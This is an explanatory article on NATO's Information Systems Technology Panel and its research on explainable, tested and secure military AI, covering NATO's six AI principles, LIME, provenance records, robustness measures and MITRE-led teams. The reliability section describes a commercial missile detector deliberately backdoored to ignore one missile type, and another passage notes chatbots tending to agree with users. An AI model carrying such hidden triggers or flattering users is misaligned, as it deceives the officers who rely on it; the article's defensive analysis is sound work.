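# NATO's Information Systems Technology Panel on explainable and trustworthy AI

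## The panel, its work on AI, and NATO's six principles

The Information Systems Technology (IST) Panel is a committee of experts through which NATO countries do joint research on computing, networks and cybersecurity. It belongs to the Science and Technology Organization (STO), the NATO body through which member nations plan and carry out defence research together. Since about 2018 the panel has run meetings and study groups on when an officer may rely on machine learning in command and control (C2), the exercise of authority over assigned forces. In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for military AI. These are also relevant to that question, but they are policy rather than research and carry different weight.

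### From an idea to a report

The STO grew out of an aerospace research group that NATO formed in 1952 and takes its present authority from a 2012 charter, according to NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2023* (2023). A board of senior national research officials governs the STO, and six panels and a modelling and simulation group organise the research under it. NATO STO's *CPoW 2024* (2024) lists all seven as "Scientific and Technical Committees", so the IST Panel sometimes appears as a committee in newer documents.

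Each panel includes representatives of the member nations and NATO bodies, along with recognised scientists, engineers and analysts. Panels usually meet twice a year, for two to five days. A support office near Paris handles administration but does no research, and nations pay for the experts they send, so the panel can study only what enough countries are willing to staff. In the 2023 programme, about 5,000 scientists and engineers worked on more than 300 activities across all seven committees. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) now puts the network at more than 6,000.

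An idea can come from a nation, a NATO body, a panel member or any scientist in the network. If the panel is unsure whether a subject merits a long study, it sets up an exploratory team. VTUSP's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2023* (2023), a Czech list of proposed STO activities, describes this stage as preparatory talks that settle the aims and content of the main activity. Wikiwand's *NATO Science and Technology Organization* calls it a feasibility study and says a panel sometimes skips it when an idea already has enough support.

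The next step is a written proposal, which at least four nations must back and the panel must approve unanimously. The proposal then goes to the STO's board under a "silence procedure", and the activity starts if no one objects within two weeks. A subject that needs sustained work usually goes to a research task group, a multinational team that ends by writing a technical report. In a 2019 circular relaying a notice from the Turkish defence ministry, Rahmi Er gave the time limits as one year for an exploratory team and three for a task group. Other activities last one to three days. They include symposia and specialists' meetings, whose papers the STO collects as proceedings. An appointed expert may also assess the papers in a technical evaluation report.

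A subject that passes through both stages can take four years to reach a report, plus the time for approvals. That is a long time in machine learning. For example, a task group that opened in 2021 would have set its work plan before ChatGPT was released.

### What a report can do

The STO's reports are advisory. The rules on unanimity and silence determine whether a study starts, but they do not oblige any government to follow its findings. A recommendation takes effect when somebody with authority adopts it, such as a ministry writing a contract or a national body that certifies equipment. The STO's own showcase example is a model of how military vehicles cope with different terrain. A team of 53 scientists and engineers built it over three years, and nations can now use it when they choose what to buy.

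Findings can also reach the wider alliance through publications such as NATO STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* on AI, the fifth in a series, which presented results of STO research. Other bodies are responsible for AI policy, led by the Digital Policy Committee, which oversees NATO's digital transformation in general.

Secrecy limits what an outsider can learn from the panel's work. The VTUSP list uses five markings, from public release to NATO Secret. A title in a public programme shows that several nations thought a subject worth an expert's time, but not what the experts found.

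### The six principles

On 21 October 2021, NATO (2021) announced that defence ministers had agreed the alliance's first AI strategy, and it published a summary. At the front of that summary NATO set six Principles of Responsible Use, to which the Allies and NATO itself commit for the AI applications they develop or consider deploying:

- Lawfulness: development and use must accord with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply.
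- Responsibility and accountability: people must apply appropriate judgement and care, with "clear human responsibility".
- Explainability and traceability: applications "will be appropriately understandable and transparent", and the means to this include "the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". The principle also takes in "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms at either a NATO and/or national level".
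- Reliability: applications will have "explicit, well-defined use cases". Their "safety, security, and robustness" will be "subject to testing and assurance within those use cases", and this holds "across their entire life cycle". Established NATO or national certification procedures are among the means.
- Governability: applications must allow for appropriate interaction between people and machines, for the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and for steps such as switching a system off when it behaves in unintended ways.
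- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and in data sets.

The explainability principle does not specify to whom AI should be "appropriately" understandable. A staff officer with two minutes, an engineer who maintains the software and an investigator after an accident need quite different things. The methods the principle names are mostly checks that an institution carries out, so a defence ministry could plausibly argue that thorough documentation and an audit satisfy it, even if the system gives its operator no reason for a particular output.

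The reliability principle is firmer because it ties test evidence to a defined use case. Tests of software that finds vehicles in summer photographs would not cover its use in winter or with another sensor, unless the defined use case included those conditions. But the principle doesn't specify a maximum error rate or how much testing is enough.

The principles carry much more political weight than a panel report because ministers agreed to them, but they are general. NATO calls them a baseline for Allies, some of whom already had national principles, and states that they do not supersede existing obligations. A year later, ministers also endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice.

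The revised strategy, which NATO (2024) released on 10 July 2024, kept all six principles. Again, the public at first had only an official summary, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) remarked on how few details it gave. According to the summary, NATO raised the number of desired outcomes from six to nine and added generative AI, which produces text, code, images and sound, to the strategy. NATO wanted these tools in use "as soon as possible" where they apply, but called the safety concerns significant, particularly for military use.

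The most important additions for the panel's subject concern testing. In the revised text, NATO calls for an alliance-wide "landscape" of testing, evaluation, verification and validation that draws on test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. It also calls for standards, assessment templates and review processes. NATO says test facilities must be able to determine whether an application can be used safely and in line with the principles. It admits that it needs to know more about which skilled testers and certification services exist.

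So the revision gives more detail about who should gather evidence but does not define an adequate explanation. It may also have made the reliability principle harder to apply. The text distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from "frontier or foundation" models, which serve many purposes. The principle's requirement for testing within a well-defined use case is easy to apply to narrow AI, but for a general model somebody must first decide which uses the test should cover.

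### Four terms

The terms in this field overlap in meaning, but the differences between them matter. Suppose software analyzes drone footage and marks one vehicle as a missile launcher.

Explainability is the degree to which the people concerned can understand why the software produced that mark. The display might help by highlighting the shape on the roof that led to the result. Traceability is being able to reconstruct afterwards which data, models and people led to a decision, including which drone supplied the footage, which version of the software processed it and who accepted the mark. A system can have either property without the other. It might keep complete logs of a model nobody understands, or show a convincing explanation on the screen but not record the software version, which would leave an investigator with little to use.

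Assurance means gathering evidence that a system will behave as required in its intended use. For the launcher detector, that would include trials on footage similar to what it will process in service. Assurance does not strictly require explanation, since a long and relevant test record is evidence even when no one can say how the model works internally. Explanations can still help testers, for instance by showing that a detector responds to the background instead of the vehicle.

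Warranted trust means relying on a system to the degree that it is reliable for the task. An officer can get this wrong by accepting every mark from a poor detector or by ignoring a good one. None of the six principles mentions trust, but they commit the Allies to making applications understandable, tested and controllable. This should help people rely on them to the right degree, but finding out whether it does requires studying people as much as software.

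### What came before the principles, and what came after

| Date | Activity | Subject | Relation to the principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IST-160, specialists' meeting | Big data and AI for military decision making | Before |
| Under way in 2020 | IST-157 | Human considerations in AI for C2 | Before |
| 5–6 October 2021 | IST-190, symposium | AI, machine learning and big data for hybrid military operations | Before, by about two weeks |
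| 2023 | Two exploratory teams | Preparatory studies | After |
| 2024–2027 | IST-215, task group | AI assurance and security | After |
| October 2025 | IST-210, symposium | AI security and assurance for military systems | After |
| 2026–2029 | IST-235, task group | Explainable AI in defence and security | After |

An activity's number also roughly indicates when it opened, because the numbers broadly follow the order in which activities open. It is a weaker guide to when the activity finished. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler*, a list of the panel's current and planned work, gives the 2026 symposium the number IST-224 and a period starting in 2024. By this numbering, IST-173, which drew up a roadmap for AI in military decision making, and IST-178 both opened between IST-160 and IST-190, before NATO adopted the principles in October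 2021. IST-192 closely follows IST-190, so it may also have opened before then and finished later. IST-HFM-225, a joint activity with the Human Factors and Medicine Panel, falls between activities that opened in 2024 and 2025, so it clearly came after the principles.

The early activities cannot have been attempts to carry out the principles, but IST-157 shows that human control was already a concern. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), from NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (C2COE), introduced the study by quoting earlier multinational work on how much control people should keep over systems with autonomous capability.

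After 2021, "assurance" and "security" replace "big data" in the titles, and by 2025 the panel was planning exploratory teams on the responsible development of military AI (IST-ET-131) and on frameworks for weighing its risks and opportunities (IST-ET-137). The principles may have prompted some of this, but military AI was also moving from research into service, which would have raised the same questions without them. NATO S&T Journal has invited extended versions of selected IST-210 papers for a special issue, which should make part of the later work easier to judge.

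Work on explainability has moved more slowly. The task group explicitly devoted to it, IST-235, runs from 2026 to 2029, alongside IST-236 on visual analytics for human-centred AI. If IST-235 follows the usual pattern, its report will be published about eight years after ministers made explainability a principle.

### The IST-190 symposium

IST-190, a symposium held on 5 and 6 October 2021, gives the fullest view of the panel's thinking when the principles appeared. NATO STO included it with IST-157 in its highlights for 2021. Some of its 34 papers dealt with explaining a model's output, and others with keeping models robust, meaning able to maintain their performance when conditions differ from those they were built for. Roy Streit, the appointed evaluator, used the papers to compile a list of what military users would need from such systems. The list is one expert's synthesis of the papers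 rather than a direct experimental result, and the nations did not adopt it as a requirement. It is useful partly because the speakers had prepared their papers before the ministers published anything, which makes it a fairly independent check on whether the principles cover what researchers thought was missing.

Streit's first request was for recommendations that come with an explanation. This corresponds to NATO's principle of explainability and traceability, but less closely than the similar wording suggests. Streit wanted a particular recommendation explained to the person who must act on it, whereas the principle is that applications should be understandable in general, which review procedures may largely achieve.

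The need for accurate self-assessment of reliability belongs under the reliability principle, but the gap is wider here. Testing within a use case measures how often a system is right overall, whereas Streit wanted the system to indicate how far its output can be relied on in the case at hand. Suppose a detector is right in 90 of 100 trials and reports 90 per cent confidence in every result. Its confidence is accurate on average, and it might well pass a certification test, but an officer could not tell which ten results were wrong. A useful self-assessment would give those ten visibly lower scores, which NATO's wording does not require.

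Data provenance, a record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way, fits NATO's principles best. It falls under traceability because nobody can reconstruct how a decision was made without it. It also supports bias mitigation, which covers data sets as well. However, the traceability principle mentions "sources" only in passing, as one means of making applications transparent, and does not require a record for each item of data.

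Streit's last need was for sanity checks for the human in the loop, meaning a quick way for the person who approves a recommendation to see whether it is plausible. Governability is the closest principle, supported by responsibility and accountability. But governability mainly covers systems that behave in unintended ways, and its strongest remedy is to switch them off. A sanity check must also catch wrong recommendations from software that is running as designed, because an officer who has no reason to suspect a problem will not switch it off. Trials with real users, such as the later ANTICIPE trials of decision support, are needed to find out whether people notice such errors.

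Streit's list omits lawfulness and covers bias mitigation only through provenance. This is probably because the principles are institutional commitments about how to develop and use AI, while Streit, the symposium's evaluator, was describing what users need to accept or reject a recommendation. A nation could follow the principles in its procedures and still fail to give users what they need to make that decision.

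## Explaining a model's output to officers and analysts

Researchers at the panel's meetings treated explanation as a military problem three years before NATO made it a principle. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, which Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues presented at IST-160 in 2018, lists three main obstacles to military machine learning: poor transparency, manipulated inputs and a shortage of training data.

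Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency were mainly concerned with deep neural networks. These consist of many layers of simple computing units, and training sets a number for the strength of each connection between units. A network that steers a car needs several hundred thousand of these numbers, and nobody can read them as rules. The researchers thought it might matter even more that such a system cannot explain its reasoning to the person who has to decide.

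### The methods available in 2018

How much transparency a system needs depends on who uses it and why. Svenmarck and colleagues, drawing on work by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, listed five things a user may want: grounds for trust, insight into possible causes, knowledge of the system's limits, extra information about a recommendation, and fairness. They warned that trust is hard to interpret because it may come from the system's performance or just from the user feeling comfortable with it.

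One option is to use a model simple enough to inspect. The paper's main example is the Bayesian rule list, a series of "if, then, else" statements that an algorithm derives from data. A rule list for estimating the risk of stroke performed about as well as other machine learning methods, and doctors could read it as easily as the less accurate scoring systems they already had. Another model classifies text by counting words and weighting each by how likely it is to occur in each class. An improved version beat other methods on texts including forum posts about the death penalty, and remained readable.

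So a readable model isn't always a worse one. But these examples used medical records and text, while much military data consists of images. In one cited sonar study, a deep network found more dummy mines than a traditional classifier and raised fewer false alarms. A navy that insisted on a readable model for this task might miss some mines that a deep network would find.

The alternative is to keep the network and explain its results. Svenmarck and colleagues described two families of methods for this. Activation maximisation computes the input that would most strongly trigger a given output, such as the image the network would most strongly classify as a tank. These images often look unnatural. They also represent a whole class of objects, so they don't help an officer assess one doubtful image.

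Methods in the other family highlight the parts of a particular image that contributed to its classification. A common version, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the output would change if each part of the image changed slightly. This can mislead. If a tree hides the front of a lorry, the analysis may highlight the hidden part because revealing it would change the result. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this problem by accounting for both what is in the image and how the model reacts to it.

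Planning software already contains a model of which actions are possible and what they lead to, so it can explain why it chose an action, why another is impossible or why the plan has to change. For command and control, these explanations may be closer to what a staff officer wants than a highlighted picture.

The work also draws on a review of how people explain things to each other by Tim Miller, who studies explanation in AI. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They pick out one or two causes instead of listing all of them, and they explain in conversation. A static heat map does little of this. It might show why the software labelled a vehicle a launcher, but not why it labelled it a launcher instead of a fuel truck, and the officer can't ask it follow-up questions.

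Svenmarck and colleagues concluded that the military could probably use many of these advances, but that someone first had to work out its requirements. Those on risk, data quality and law might be very different from civilian ones, and some kinds of transparency might not apply. They also called for more use of social science and of visual analytics, which combines interactive displays with automated analysis. They reviewed existing work and did not test any of the methods on officers. Their paper also predates chatbots that can write fluent explanations.

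### How LIME explains one output

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is not among the methods in the Swedish review, although Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published it in 2016. It is a good example because it works on almost any model and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. To explain one output of a model f, the software does the following:

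1. It perturbs the input, making many altered copies of the case, for instance by removing features or hiding patches of an image.
2. It queries the model with each copy and records the output. It does not need to know how the model works inside.
3. It weights each copy by how close it is to the original case. The function π sets these weights.
4. It fits a simple model g, such as a weighted sum of features, choosing the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

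L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f, usually as a sum of squared errors that gives more weight to copies closer to the original input. Ω penalizes complexity, for example by counting the features that g uses. The user is shown g as the explanation.

Suppose a threat scorer rates ships from 0 to 1 based on whether they are fast and whether they lack a transponder, the device that broadcasts a ship's identity and position. These two yes/no features give only four possible cases, so the software can query them all. The table shows two versions of the scorer, which differ only in the last case, and the best linear fit to each with all cases weighted equally.

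| Ship | Original scorer | Linear fit | Changed scorer | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, no transponder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Slow, no transponder | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Fast, with transponder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Slow, with transponder | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

For the original scorer, the explanation g = 0.2 + 0.3 × fast + 0.4 × no transponder matches the scorer's output exactly in all four cases, so an officer who learns from it that speed added 0.3 to the score has learned something true about the scorer.

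In the changed version, the effect of speed depends on the transponder. Speed adds 0.3 for a ship without a transponder but only 0.1 for a ship with one. A weighted sum cannot represent this interaction, so the best fit is g = 0.35 + 0.2 × fast + 0.3 × no transponder, which is off by only 0.05 in every case. Yet for the fast ship without a transponder, an officer would conclude that speed had added 0.2, when slowing the ship down would lower its score by 0.3. Adding a term for ships that are both fast and without a transponder would fix the fit but make the explanation more complicated.

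The explanation also depends on the weights, which define how close each case is to the one being explained. Suppose the officer is asking about the fast ship without a transponder, and the engineer gives that case a weight of 1, cases with one change a weight of 0.5, and the case with two changes 0.25. The contributions then become about 0.23 for speed and 0.33 for the missing transponder, even though the scorer and the ship are the same as before.

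The penalty can even remove a feature. With the original scorer and equal weights, an explanation that uses only the transponder is off by 0.15 in each case, for a total squared error of 0.09. If Ω adds 0.1 per feature, this explanation totals 0.19, while the perfect one with two features totals 0.20. LIME would therefore leave out speed, though speed changes every score by 0.3.

LIME can still be useful, but a display that shows only the contributions leaves out information the officer needs. It should at least include the size of the error. Even a perfect fit explains only how the scorer reached its answer, which may be wrong, for example if the scorer treats every fast fishing boat as a threat.

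### Chess moves and a Janes data set

Felix Govaers's paper at the 2021 IST-190 symposium used chess moves as a stand-in for military operations. Chess is convenient for early work because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a strong program can check whether a recommended move was good. A headquarters has incomplete reports and an opponent who may do something nobody has modelled, and it may never find out whether another decision would have been better. An explanation that works for a chess move would still have to work for a decision made with missing information. Streit, the symposium's evaluator, judged that the paper needed more evidence.

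Allied Command Transformation, which prepares NATO's future forces and methods, tested the explainability principle using four models on a data set from the defence intelligence publisher Janes. The test came from NATO's modelling and simulation group, so it isn't a finding of the IST Panel. The test is closer to military work than chess is, but four models on one data set are a narrow basis for conclusions about other kinds of data, such as drone footage or radio intercepts.

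### Keeping a record of a decision

Methods like LIME address explainability. For traceability, Douglas Lange and colleagues proposed provenance graphs, which record how a decision came about. In the abstract of a later paper, *Autonomous decision provenance as a requirement for building trust*, Lange called this kind of tracking a foundational capability for transparency and accountability. The research used a simple model standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium.

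That standard has three basic kinds of node. Entities are things such as an image or a report, activities are processes that use or produce them, and agents are the people, organisations or software responsible. Links between nodes record, for example, that an activity used one entity and generated another. For the launcher detector from the previous section, the drone image and the mark would be entities, the detection run would be an activity, and the software and the officer would be agents.

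An investigator can follow the links backwards from a bad decision to its sources. If engineers discover a fault in one software version, they can also follow the links forwards to every mark it produced, which an explanation of a single mark wouldn't let them do. They can then warn the officers who relied on those marks.

But the graph doesn't show why the software made the mark. It would look the same whether the software had responded to the shape on the vehicle's roof or to the road behind it. Lange's abstract describes a way to build explanations on top of the record, using "Rhetorical Structure Graphs" that add knowledge about the subject and how to present it. Somebody has to supply that knowledge, and it can be wrong even when every entry in the record is right. Readers should be able to tell which parts of an explanation come from the record and which parts somebody added.

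### Visual analytics and the case for central monitoring

At IST-210 in October 2025, Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues responded in detail to the Swedish researchers' call for work on visual analytics. Their position paper, *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposed visual analytics as the main channel between people and AI in data analysis, and set out a framework and a research programme. The seven authors came from defence laboratories, military academies, a company and a NATO agency.

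Lavigne and colleagues focus on work that lies between manual analysis and full automation. The analyst and the software do the task together, in a continuous exchange, while people approve actions and keep the authority to decide. In intelligence work, for example, the software might pick out an unusual pattern in a large stream of sensor data. The analyst could then examine the details, trace where the data came from and compare the pattern with other reports. Lavigne and colleagues argue that software can find statistical regularities but cannot explain why they matter, so the analyst must still judge cause and intent.

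An analyst who can change a filter and see the result change is in effect asking a series of "what if" questions. This is closer to the conversation that Miller's review describes than looking at a single heat map. The display can also be tailored to the user. The authors complain that AI tools in cybersecurity often raise an alert that gives only the suspicious indicator and no context. A forensic analyst and a system administrator need different information about the same alert, so the authors want designers to work out what each user is looking for before choosing a display.

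Lavigne and colleagues are more sceptical about explanation methods as a safeguard. They argue that people want to rely on a tool, and that explanations can increase trust in its output but are often only a "necessary crutch" for the end user. They accept that questioning a system's reasoning can save lives in high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnosis. In those cases, they write, designers must build explanation in from the start and not stick it on an unreliable model like a "Band-Aid".

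Developers can't guarantee that an AI system works correctly. They often don't know where it will be used, and secrecy rules may forbid them to know. Lavigne and colleagues therefore propose monitoring AI the way large organisations already monitor their networks, through a security operations centre. Staff there collect data from the whole organisation, look for suspicious behaviour and coordinate the response.

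For AI, the centre would need new kinds of data, including signs of drift. Data drift means the inputs have changed since training, for example when a detector trained in summer starts to receive winter images. Concept drift means the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, for example because smugglers have started to use another type of boat. Operators would need a basic understanding of the models and a display that connects technical signals to the organisation's goals and hazards. If something looked wrong, they could return to an earlier version of a model, quarantine suspect data, order retraining or open a formal investigation.

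The proposal makes sense for problems that appear only across many cases. A single officer would be unlikely to notice that a detector's error rate had risen from 5 to 8 per cent over a month, but a central team with reliable feedback on errors might. However, an officer can't use central monitoring, or an overall test score, to judge whether one particular mark is wrong, so it can't replace explanation at the screen.

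Lavigne and colleagues offer no user study, and they list assessment on military data and NATO-relevant scenarios as future work. Their expectation that showing uncertainty clearly will increase users' confidence is therefore a prediction. It is also odd in some cases, because an analyst who sees that a result is very uncertain should trust it less.

### Explanations in fluent prose

Large language models could let an officer ask why the software preferred "launcher" to "fuel truck" and get an answer in plain language, a kind of conversation that older methods lack. IST-HFM-225, a specialists' meeting on military applications of generative AI, took place in Wachtberg, Germany, on 18–20 March 2025, according to the Royal Military Academy's *IST-HFM-225*, an entry in a Belgian research portal.

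At IST-238, a meeting on the same subject a year later, Atkinson (2026) warned in *Decision-Forcing Under Generative Coherence* that a coherent account can be wrong. Besides containing invented facts, a fluent story can hide ambiguity and lead people to settle on one interpretation too early, which Atkinson considers especially dangerous in influence operations and in managing escalation. Lavigne and colleagues add that chatbots tend to agree with their users. An analyst who already suspects that a vehicle is a launcher may get a well-written argument for that view when a list of competing explanations would be more useful.

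Such an answer is also harder to check than a LIME explanation. In the threat scorer example, anyone can compare g with f and find the error of 0.05. A paragraph of prose has no such number, so to find out whether it describes what the detector responded to, someone would have to test its claims, for example by editing out the shape on the roof and running the detector again.

Atkinson's remedy is to use AI before a decision, to widen the range of interpretations and bring out tensions between them. In the wargames Atkinson designs, the language model develops the story and its consequences but is not allowed to recommend actions or rank options. Three groups of second-year undergraduates played five weekly rounds of a business version. One group reported more uncertainty and pressure, another found the game more stable, and the third felt more detached. The groups had different generated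 starting situations, so these differences could have come from the material as much as from the players. The exercise also did not measure whether anyone could tell a sound explanation from a merely fluent one.

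## Evidence of reliability: robustness, security and certification

An officer can't tell from a sound explanation of one output how often the system is wrong, or whether somebody has tampered with it. De Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021) addressed this gap in *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, which won the best paper award at IST-190. They argued that many projects studied how to manipulate machine learning systems, but too few studied how to make them more robust. They thought robustness might require fundamental changes to training, testing and validation. The paper's ten authors included Luotsinen, who worked on the Swedish review of explanation methods, and Lange, who proposed provenance graphs.

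The abstract is largely a plan for a research task group. It is good evidence of what the researchers thought was missing in 2021, but it contains no test results.

### A fault that ordinary tests miss

De Marchi and colleagues were particularly worried about commercial models, because a buyer may be unable to tell from the finished product how the supplier trained it. Their example is a missile detector that someone has deliberately trained to ignore one type of missile. The model could be so large and complex that nobody would find the manipulation.

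An overall test score might not reveal the fault either. Suppose the buyer tests the detector on 2,000 recorded launches, of which 20 show the missile in question. A detector that misses all 20 and catches everything else scores 99 per cent. If the buyer has no recordings of that missile, the detector scores 100 per cent. Separate scores for each missile type would expose the fault if the recordings included that missile, but a manipulated model might respond to some other property that nobody thought to check.

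This is why transparency is part of robustness as well as an aid to the user. The planned task group was to study how developers must document their systems so that customers don't fall victim to this kind of manipulation. A record of where the training data came from gives the buyer evidence that can't be obtained from the model itself. An explanation on an officer's screen is different, because it might look reasonable for every missile the detector does report, even if the detector misses others. Documentation has limits too, since an honest supplier may unknowingly have used data that someone else had corrupted.

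Manipulation can also happen after training. Military sensors increasingly feed data straight into software for fast analysis, so an opponent may try to deceive the software by giving the sensors something false to record. De Marchi and colleagues wanted sensor input to be unpredictable enough that fake data would not compromise the analysis.

They paired robustness with accountability, which they judged by whether someone could later verify that a decision was correct given the information available at the time. They thought this would require major changes to systems that offer only "take it or leave it" output, especially systems that keep learning in service. They also expected the documentation to reach "non-human" complexity. If so, investigators would need software to read the record, and someone would have to check that software too.

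### Measuring robustness

There is no single number for robustness, and reasonable measures can disagree. The simplest approach is to test a system under several conditions and compare the scores. Here are invented results for two vehicle detectors:

| Detector | Summer | Rain | Snow | Average | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 94% | 60% | 83.3% | 60% |
| B | 86% | 84% | 80% | 83.3% | 80% |

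If A(c) is the accuracy under condition c, the average over n conditions is (1/n) × Σ A(c), and the worst case is min A(c). The two detectors have the same average accuracy, but detector B is far more accurate in the worst case. A commander who will fight only in summer should still prefer detector A. Some engineers might instead report the share of accuracy retained when conditions change, A(snow) / A(summer), which is 0.63 for detector A and 0.93 for detector B. This ratio can mislead, because a useless detector that is right half the time in every season would score a perfect 1.

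Another measure applies to a single input. The robustness radius is the size of the smallest change that would alter the model's answer:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the input, f is the model, δ is a change to the input and ‖δ‖ is the size of that change. Suppose an alarm combines two sensor readings, a and b, into a score of 3a + 4b − 10 and sounds when the score is positive. With a = 4 and b = 2, the score is 10. For a weighted sum like this, the radius is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so r = 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 2, and no combined change to the readings smaller than 2 can silence the alarm.

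Deep networks have no such formula, but engineers can sometimes prove that the radius is at least a certain size, or they can search for a small change that fools the model. Finding one proves that the model is fragile at that point, but a failed search proves very little because a more determined opponent might still succeed. The radius also covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure. A camouflage net changes a large part of an image, so a large radius is almost no evidence that the model will cope with one.

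An engineer choosing between two training methods can use the radius, but a buyer setting an acceptance test probably cares more about the worst conditions the system will operate in. An officer needs to know whether today's conditions resemble any of the tested ones, and can't tell from either number without a record of the tests.

If a system passes 299 independent trials without a failure, its engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time, they need 2,995. These figures assume that the trials represent actual use, so a buyer who wants the same assurance for summer, rain and snow separately needs three sets of trials. The assumption fails if an opponent chooses the moment and the disguise.

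### Uncertainty that more data can reduce

Streit wanted systems to indicate how far an officer can rely on a particular output. This is difficult partly because a model can be unsure for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, for example when an image is too blurred for anyone to identify the vehicle, and more training data won't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data of the right kind can reduce it.

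Engineers can estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by training several models for the same task and comparing their answers. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Entropy is 1 when p is 50 per cent and falls to 0 when the model is certain. The entropy of the models' average answer gives the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder is epistemic.

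| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred vehicle | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar vehicle | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

An officer who saw only the average would see 50 per cent in both cases, but should respond to them differently. If the vehicle is blurred, the officer could send the drone back for a better picture. A better picture may not help the software much with an unfamiliar vehicle, so the officer should ask a human analyst, and the engineers should look for more training examples.

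The estimate fails when all the models have the same gap in their training data. If the data contain no examples of a new type of decoy, both models may classify it as a launcher with 99 per cent confidence, and the calculation will show almost no uncertainty of either kind.

### When several nations' systems form a chain

Shared gaps matter even more in a coalition. Suppose one nation's software detects a vehicle, another's identifies it and a third's matches it to a unit. Each works 95 per cent of the time, and all three must work for the result to be right. The reliability of the chain depends on whether the failures happen together:

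| How failures occur | Chain works | Right results in 1,000 cases, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail in the same cases | 95% | 950 |
| Independently | 0.95³ = 85.7% | 857 |
| Never in the same case | 100% − 3 × 5% = 85% | 850 |

Three components with identical scores can therefore produce anywhere from 50 to 150 wrong results. A chain of ten such components works 95 per cent of the time if the failures coincide, about 60 per cent if the failures are independent and 50 per cent if they never overlap.

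Coinciding failures make a chain more reliable, but they reduce the benefit of having backups. Suppose the three nations instead run three launcher detectors side by side, and one correct detection is enough. If each detector independently misses 5 per cent of launchers, all three miss the same launcher about once in 8,000 cases. If they always miss the same launchers, they miss one in 20, the same as a single detector. This could easily happen if all three nations bought detectors built on the same commercial model.

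Even the 85 per cent is a minimum only if each component still works 95 per cent of the time inside the chain. The identification software may have achieved its score on clean, well-centred images but receive badly cropped ones from the detector. Only testing the whole chain can show this, ideally on cases in which the components perform poorly. For that, nations must share models, data or at least lists of failures, which they may be reluctant to do because such lists could also help an adversary defeat the system.

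### The exploratory teams of 2023

Two of the panel's exploratory teams took up these problems in 2023. Tien Pham of MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federal research centres, helped propose both teams, and MITRE staff led them. Trifiletti reports in *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise* that more than ten countries and NATO bodies backed the proposals and that the teams started work in Paris in March.

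Eric Bloedorn and Diane Kotras led IST-ET-124, the team on faster AI adoption. They set out to adapt MITRE's "maturity model", a method for assessing how ready an organisation is to use AI, so that groups across NATO could compare their practices. The model covers basic questions, such as whether an organisation has suitable data, rules, skilled staff and a budget for maintenance. These affect reliability because even a well-tested detector will get worse if nobody has the money to retrain it when the enemy changes vehicles. But an organisation with a high maturity rating can still buy a bad model, because the rating describes only the organisation.

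Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville led IST-ET-125, a team on threats to coalition AI systems. They started from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways adversaries attack AI. The team wanted to share protected information about threats and weaknesses, improve defences and develop exercises in which friendly experts play the attacker. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that the team was preparing examples to show what attacks on industry and government systems might look like in NATO's uses of AI.

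Liaghati also argued that ordinary cybersecurity reduces these risks much less than people assume. This is plausible because the missile detector's owner, for example, could protect the network perfectly and still be running a model that someone had corrupted before delivery.

MITRE pointed to a scheme in American aviation as a way around the reluctance to share failures. Trifiletti describes how MITRE collects safety data from companies and government, removes the identities and returns the results to everyone. The scheme is a good precedent for reporting accidents, but it is less clear whether it would work as well for military AI. Airlines all gain from safer flying, whereas a nation that reports a weak detector has to trust every recipient to keep the weakness from an enemy.

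The leaders described all of these aims while the work was still under way. Both teams hoped to become task groups, and apparently did. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) lists three task groups on the same subjects starting that year: IST-214 on AI adoption and interoperability, IST-215 on AI assurance and security, and IST-221 on defending machine learning systems against attack. The programme gives only titles, so the succession is an inference from subject and timing, though a fairly safe one. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence lists all three as running until 2027.

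NATO also planned to use the exploratory teams' findings when it updated its AI strategy. The July 2024 revision put more weight on testing, which the teams presumably wanted, but they may not have caused the change.

### The IST-210 symposium

The panel brought this work together at the IST-210 symposium in McLean, Virginia, in October 2025. Lavigne and colleagues' position paper was only one contribution, so it does not represent the meeting's overall findings.

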